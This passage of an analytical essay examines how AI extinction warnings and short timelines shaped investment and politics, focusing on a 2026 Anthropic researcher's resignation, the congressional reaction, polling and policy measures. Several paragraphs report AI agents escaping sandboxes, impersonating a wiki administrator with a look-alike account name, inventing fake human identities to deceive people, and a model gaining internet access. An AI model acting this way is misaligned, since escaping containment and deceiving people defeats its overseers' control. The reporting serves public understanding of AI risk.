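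Marcus offers no comparison that could test this. Investment in AI has been heavy almost continuously since ChatGPT, so some of it would have followed any warning even if the warning had no effect. Better AI models also prompt both warnings and investment. To separate the effect of warnings from that of better models, a researcher could show investors the same capability forecast with and without a warning of extinction, or check whether chipmakers' shares rise after unexpected warnings. In its own caption, Jacobin claims only that talk of extinction "hasn’t hurt business", which is much easier to defend than the claim that it has helped.

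Investors also had their own reasons to back AI companies. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks AI companies attract money by promising to replace workers, with the employer keeping half of each fired worker's salary and paying the other half to the AI company. An investor can believe in that business without having heard of extinction risk. Company leaders have also predicted plenty of short timelines, so investors who wanted an exciting date didn't need to get one from a safety campaigner. The economist Servaas Storm lists Elon Musk's prediction that his company's model would reach AGI by 2025 or 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg's statement that superintelligence was "in sight".

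The evidence is better that warnings helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI. Ben Landau-Taylor traces the connections in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, was a major donor to AI safety. OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of AI, and two of them had signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference months earlier. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed up AI research, and both accepted that it might.

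These people's money and ideas reached the companies, so the timing was more than a coincidence. It is harder to know what would have happened without them. Other researchers were working on the same technology for ordinary reasons. In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Without the early safety movement, different companies might lead the field today and AI might have arrived somewhat later, but someone would probably still have built it.

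Landau-Taylor's history is also mostly about the claim that AI could become enormously powerful, and much less about when that would happen. He notes that Yudkowsky and other leading thinkers in the movement weren't strongly committed to short timelines, so leaving out the date might not have prevented the effect he describes.

### The race with China

Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake to happen again with governments. He argues that if advocates convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, it will develop AI for the military rather than stop it through regulation. He says Washington has developed every powerful new technology of the past century for military use.

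A mistaken fear of a rival's timeline can set off a race, as happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The letter helped to start the American programme, but Germany never came close to a working bomb. Dangerous technologies do not always lead to races, however. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, and most countries later agreed to ban such weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were very useful, which made them easier to give up than AI would be.

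Many members of Congress already see AI as a contest. *What Washington Says About AGI* scored their statements on how much China motivated their views, and found that most were thinking about relations with China when they spoke about AI. The most conservative members were more likely to think only about China. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. That finding both supports and weakens Landau-Taylor's argument, because it suggests that most members were worried about China without having accepted any forecast of imminent AGI.

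How a legislator responds to a short timeline depends on whether they think anyone can control the technology. A date of 2027 leaves no time for a treaty, so a sprint looks sensible to legislators who think the winner of the race will have control. Those who think nobody can control it would see no value in winning and would take the same date as a reason to stop. Advocates who stress the date more than the problem of control may therefore lead legislators to support the race. Some legislators have understood both the short timeline and the problem of control. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked at a hearing on China what would happen if China or Russia lost control of their own systems, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out until it was safe.

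### Emergency powers and slow institutions

Power tends to move to the executive when a legislature seems to have no time to act. At the launch of IST's survey, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called Congress slow and recommended looking for what the government could do under its existing powers. That is reasonable advice if the danger is close, but presidents can reverse each other's orders, and a power used to stop a dangerous experiment may help a later president punish a company.

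Sobel's amendment would define an AI emergency as a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. This definition would be difficult to apply because a minister would have to judge what is reasonably likely, possibly within hours and on secret evidence. But Parliament can debate limits and safeguards now, and it could not do so properly in the middle of a crisis, which is a good reason to write careful emergency powers early.

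Short timelines can also make slower work look pointless. A legislator who expects superintelligence in 2027 may see no reason to train inspectors who will be ready in 2030. Landau-Taylor, by contrast, sees no good reason to expect AGI soon and thinks nobody can predict when it will come, so he would rather make governments, universities and companies more competent in general. He also objects to "buying time" because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and a delay could leave an even less capable government in charge.

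This argument has a gap, because a delay would give reformers more time to make institutions better, as he hopes they can. If they can't, his own plan fails as well. AI has also advanced faster than most forecasters expected since he wrote in January 2025, so planning only for a distant arrival is riskier than it looked then. His complaint that the movement had no agreed policy was fairer and is still partly true, since people who fear extinction disagree about export controls, safety tests and bans.

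But not all advocates have to choose between an emergency measure and a lasting institution. At a meeting in Parliament on September 7, 2026, speakers asked for licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the cybersecurity bill and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Giving the institute a legal basis would be worthwhile whether dangerous AI arrives in 2027 or 2040, so a legislator could vote for it without believing either date.

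## The September 2026 warnings and the political response

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and within days dozens of members of Congress had called for action. No earlier warning from inside an AI company had produced such a fast political reaction. But Coxon's warning came during a period of AI security incidents, a backlash against data centres and an election campaign, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction he caused.

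### What Coxon and his colleagues claimed

Coxon's sentence is about what AI developers believe, so it is strictly true if they think extinction by the end of the decade is possible, even if nothing terrible happens by then. His colleagues could therefore say immediately whether he was right.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of this at more than 10% "within the next decade". Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". He added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

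Hubinger agreed with Coxon but gave a different date. "The end of the decade" means the end of 2029 or 2030, while Hubinger's ten years end in 2036. A risk of exactly 10%, spread evenly over those ten years, would be about 3% by the end of 2029 and 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger said "more than" 10% and may not expect the risk to be spread evenly, so his figure for 2030 could be higher or lower. But someone reading both posts could easily conclude that Anthropic's head of alignment science saw a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which he hadn't said. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, instead applied the longer period to both warnings, reporting that the insiders had warned about "the next decade".

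Most of Coxon's argument was about competition. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of caring more about beating each other. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure on them, though he didn't call it fake. In his view, their researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He exposed no misconduct, although many headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that companies under pressure would start to cut corners.

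Fortune's complaint that he had not said what anyone should do was only partly fair. Fortune took his main request to be that fellow researchers "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down. But according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he also called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

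Either remedy would need companies and governments to act. The advice to call a legislator came from other people on social media. Coxon told CBS News that AI was safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it became more powerful. CBS titled a clip of the interview with his view that "prepping", such as stockpiling food, wouldn't help in an AI takeover. In the EPPM's terms, a listener who accepts all this has no self-efficacy and can only hope that other people will act.

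### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. The table shows the three for which he or Axios gives view counts.

| Who resigned | When | What the post said | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
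| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | More than 115 million by the next day |

Judging by the lines Lichtenberg quotes, only Coxon named both a specific harm and a date, so Leike's post was not "nearly identical" to Coxon's, as Lichtenberg claims. The date may therefore have helped Coxon's post spread. But three posts are far too few to show this, and Geoffrey Hinton had less effect in 2023, when he left Google, said he now expected general AI much sooner and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Views exaggerate the size of an audience because one person can produce several, so Lichtenberg goes too far when he writes of "over 100 million accounts".

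He thinks the political conditions had changed more than the argument. Hardly anyone objected to data centres when Hinton resigned. Three polling groups found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving Anthropic. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. People angry about their electricity bills may share posts attacking AI companies without expecting AI to kill them by 2030.

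Coxon gave a different explanation in an interview with Wired, described in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. He called it "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent cases of AI models escaping their sandboxes. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in the preceding months. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They made an account with the administrator's name, but with one Latin letter replaced by a similar-looking Cyrillic one. In another, agents being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute created fake human identities to deceive people. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software, but he found the incidents worrying.

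A third explanation is that Coxon's colleagues backed him up. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The prediction didn't come true. Newport wasn't very surprised by Coxon's resignation, but he was shocked that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him. Newport is only one reader, but his reaction suggests that support from current employees can make someone who remembers a false alarm take a new warning seriously.

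Chance may also have helped the post spread. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start one. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the post's reach is not evidence for or against its claims.

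All four explanations could be right. Sharma's case is the most useful comparison, because he left the same company in the same year as Coxon but reached about a hundredth as many people. Anthropic's reputation for caution can't explain that difference, because both worked there. The data-centre revolt and public reports of the incidents came in the seven months between the two resignations, but Coxon also gave a date, made a more frightening statement and had colleagues who confirmed it.

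### What members of Congress proposed

Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Solender reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, asked for urgent action. Advocacy groups also responded, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, whose statement *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* connected the resignation to earlier departures and to the recent incidents.

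The members agreed much less about what to do. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into every AI system. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups had liked that measure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to Democratic leaders.

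Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with reducing the deficit, and that everyone, including the industry, wanted it. The proposals suggest that it is less straightforward, since a kill switch is useful only if people can still stop the system, while Sanders and Casar don't want anyone to build a system that might resist. Even the select committee met some private resistance, because existing committees might lose some authority to it.

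Republicans controlled both chambers, and Solender saw no sign that their leaders considered the matter pressing. The House had four more days in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Coxon's date made that delay easier to defend than a 2027 date would have, because the end of 2029 was more than three years away.

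One report gives a more favourable picture of the Republican leaders. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, said that Cruz had become a co-sponsor of a safety-testing bill alongside Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican Senate leader. The bill would let federal regulators demand tests and stop companies from deploying models that create a catastrophic risk. The article didn't name the bill or say when the senators had joined it. It credited Coxon with bringing them together, but senators rarely negotiate such a bill in four days, so they had probably started before he resigned.

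The same article shows that a bill by itself is weak evidence that Congress will pass a law. More than 150 AI bills came before one recent Congress, and none became law. In 2023 more than 60 senators attended private forums on AI, which produced a framework but no legislation.

The most direct evidence that an alarming date can damage a speaker's credibility with a legislator comes from a House Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the member said of Coxon, adding that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. The word "usually" suggests that the member had heard such predictions before, so other people's warnings may have hurt Coxon's credibility as well as his own.

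Yet this member also thought Congress needed a better understanding of AI and supported the select committee, because it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to spend time learning about AI when a committee could do the work. Coxon had failed to persuade this member of the danger, but the attention he attracted may still have helped the proposal. This member's view is only one anonymous opinion, and it came from the party that was reacting most strongly. Representative Johnny Olszewski, another Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency", so party alone can't explain why the two members reacted so differently to the same warning.

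### The attacks on Coxon

Critics began to question Coxon's background within two days. Some of their claims are well established, some are plausible but uncertain, and some are guesses about his motives.

Coxon himself supplied several of the facts. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and its employees must stay for six before they own any shares. His resignation is a costly signal because he gave up shares he would have received two months later. Axios also reports that he still had shares in OpenAI. It isn't clear whether this financial interest gave him a reason to issue the warning or to withhold it, since his shares would lose value if governments stopped AI development and gain value if his warning made the technology look powerful.

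He had also planned his publicity to some extent. According to Gizmodo, he gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted on X. In interviews he praised *AI 2027* and said he might work for an auditing organisation or become an independent commentator, a career in which fame helps.

AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the most detailed case against Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel argues that Coxon was already a "doomer" when he joined the industry, whereas most reports implied that he became alarmed by what he saw at work. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics with technology. The college has reportedly received money from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has spent heavily on reducing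 AI risk. Goertzel also says that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that supports the movement.

The evidence for these claims varies. Goertzel takes the $20,159 figure from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but calls the exact amount "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. He offers no evidence that anyone sent Coxon into an AI company or told him when to leave, but infers a plan from the timing and from the movement's career advice, which has encouraged people to join AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel accepts that Coxon is technically able and that his fear seems heartfelt.

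If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon brought some of his fear with him, so it is weaker evidence of what people see inside AI companies. But his background has little bearing on his best-known sentence, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed that AI developers hold the belief he described. His career can't settle whether those developers are right.

Conservative websites emphasised politics and publicity. On September 10, the headline of *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) said that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Two weeks later, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) said that Coxon had denied having outside help and that new reporting revealed a public relations firm at work. This is potentially the most damaging accusation, because a false denial would be evidence that he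 is willing to mislead people. The damage depends on exactly what he denied and when the firm started, since it would not be suspicious for a researcher to hire a publicist after a hundred journalists had called.

Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, rejects the theory that the response was "astroturf", meaning paid support disguised as a popular movement. It argues that no such campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good reason to doubt that the reaction was paid for, though professional help could still have spread an already popular message further.

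The newsletter also describes disguised campaigning by Coxon's opponents. Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, an industry-funded political committee that spent millions against midterm candidates who favoured regulation. Marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, linked the organisation to two X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted violent images and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away.

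If that link is real, at least one absurdly short timeline came from people who wanted AI risk advocates to look dangerous. Few readers would have checked who ran the account, and when the 12 months are over, they will hold the failed prediction against advocates who never made it. OpenAI says it has no affiliation with either organisation and has not funded them. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, which the company says he did in a personal capacity.

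Criticism later shifted from Coxon to his former employer, Anthropic, as in Senator Moreno's October letter to Dario Amodei. *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026) reports that another researcher had also resigned from the company by September 12.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters asked Americans about AI several times that autumn. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults that began five days after Coxon's post. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed later in September. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in October. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026.

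| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 and 2026 | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals rose from 42% to 61%, conservatives went from 45% to 44% |
| Politico | Interviews September 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worried about it |
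| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8 | Speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |

The polls' different wording could explain the ten-point gap between Politico and Quinnipiac, so the gap isn't evidence that fear grew in the second half of September. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten survival. Someone who thinks the risk is small could answer "somewhat concerned", the answer 35% gave, but would not call the risk moderate in Politico's poll. In that poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain and another 20% called the risk significant.

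Wording mattered even more for policy. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for the sake of its benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a milder option if offered one. Sanders and Casar could cite Politico's poll as evidence that nearly half the country supports a pause, while their opponents could point to Quinnipiac's 30%.

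People could support the most popular proposals without accepting a predicted date, or even believing that AI could cause extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), although Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about losing control of AI. Voters worried about scammers and terrorists may want the same safety tests as those worried about an AI takeover.

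None of these findings shows that Coxon changed many minds. Only Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives has a comparison from earlier in the year. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. A warning about extinction might not change that answer, since a person can find a chatbot useful every day and still fear later systems. But the result is evidence against the idea that the September warnings turned the public against AI, and most people who were hostile to it in September seem to have been hostile already.

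The polls also provide little evidence about whether people believed a catastrophe would come "by the end of the decade". Politico asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, and Quinnipiac asked about "future" systems, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2090 could give the same answer as someone who expects one in 2029.

About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. These results are compatible, because a person may think a chief executive sincerely fears the technology and distrust him for building it anyway. That combination may help those who want to limit AI, because it gives people a reason to want outside supervision. But neither poll asked about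 Coxon, who had left the industry, so nobody knows how far the public trusted him.

### How the parties divided

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. By 2026, liberals were more worried by 17 points. All of that gap came from liberals becoming more worried, since the conservative figure moved by only one point. Alarm doesn't seem to have driven conservatives as a group to dismiss the danger, although some may have become less worried while others became more so. The people who called themselves liberal or conservative also may not have been the same in both years.

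Politico's survey found a smaller division, perhaps because it asked a different question and grouped people by their 2024 vote. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. If the poll included about 650 of each, the margin of error on that gap is about five points, so the gap is probably real but could be as small as five points. Pausing AI had the support of 58% of Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's.

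Republican voters were therefore much more concerned than Republican leaders appeared to be. Trump dismissed warnings about extinction while most of his voters saw at least a moderate risk. That leaves Republican politicians some room to support regulation without offending their supporters. But Sanders, a socialist, had become one of the best-known politicians calling for a ban, and conservative websites connected him with Coxon from the start. If voters come to see fear of AI as a left-wing cause, the partisan gap may widen. The laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied passed more easily before the parties took sides.

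### Statements, promises and laws

By early December, the politicians' statements had led to one bill, a set of voluntary commitments and a British diplomatic proposal.

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objected that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December. The bill had not become law.

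On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

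"Super Intelligence" in the accord's name is the administration's term for all AI, so the name does not show that the White House had accepted the warnings about superintelligence. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition. Trump's accord therefore uses almost the same word as Sanders and Casar's bill, but with a very different meaning.

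Within two days of Coxon's post, a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction could be near, but gave no year. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill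 in September.

| Action | Kind | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for urgency by dozens of members of Congress | Statements | Nobody |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Nobody unless it passes |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Companies that choose to keep their word |
| Executive order on "Super Intelligence" | Binding order about terminology | Federal agencies |
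| Manchester Compact | Proposal for an international agreement | Nobody yet |

The accord was much weaker on paper than the other American measure, but only the accord gave companies something to do before the end of the year. Its deadlines are also easier to check than most timeline claims, since anyone can ask the six companies on January 1 to name their auditors. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether an auditor has enough access and independence to find problems.

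### What else was pushing governments to act

Coxon's post clearly prompted many of the statements in Congress, since members responded to it by name within hours. Its influence on the later measures is less certain. Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause AI. The accord came three weeks after the post, and Burnham's speech nearly twelve weeks after. By then METR had published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is closer to Burnham's warning than anything Coxon had written.

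The incidents would have required a response even without Coxon. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Fortune (2026) reports that two companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced that it would pause some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, warned that AI was entering a frightening and less controllable phase. The week Coxon resigned, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

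*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later, more serious pause, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The White House signed its accord during those 12 days. If officials knew about the pause, it gave them a much more concrete reason to want safety teams and auditors than a researcher's statement about 2030 did.

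The companies had their own reasons to sign the accord. On September 15, two weeks before it, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. Voluntary standards can reassure the public and make a stricter law seem less necessary. The companies may also have been sincere, since several of their leaders had called for slower development.

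The November elections gave politicians a strong reason to talk about AI, at a time when at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. But candidates who supported regulation risked becoming targets for Leading the Future. The campaign also left Congress hardly any time to legislate, so the policy window was closing almost as soon as Coxon's post had helped to open it. Members could call for urgent action in September knowing that they probably wouldn't have to vote on it until 2027.
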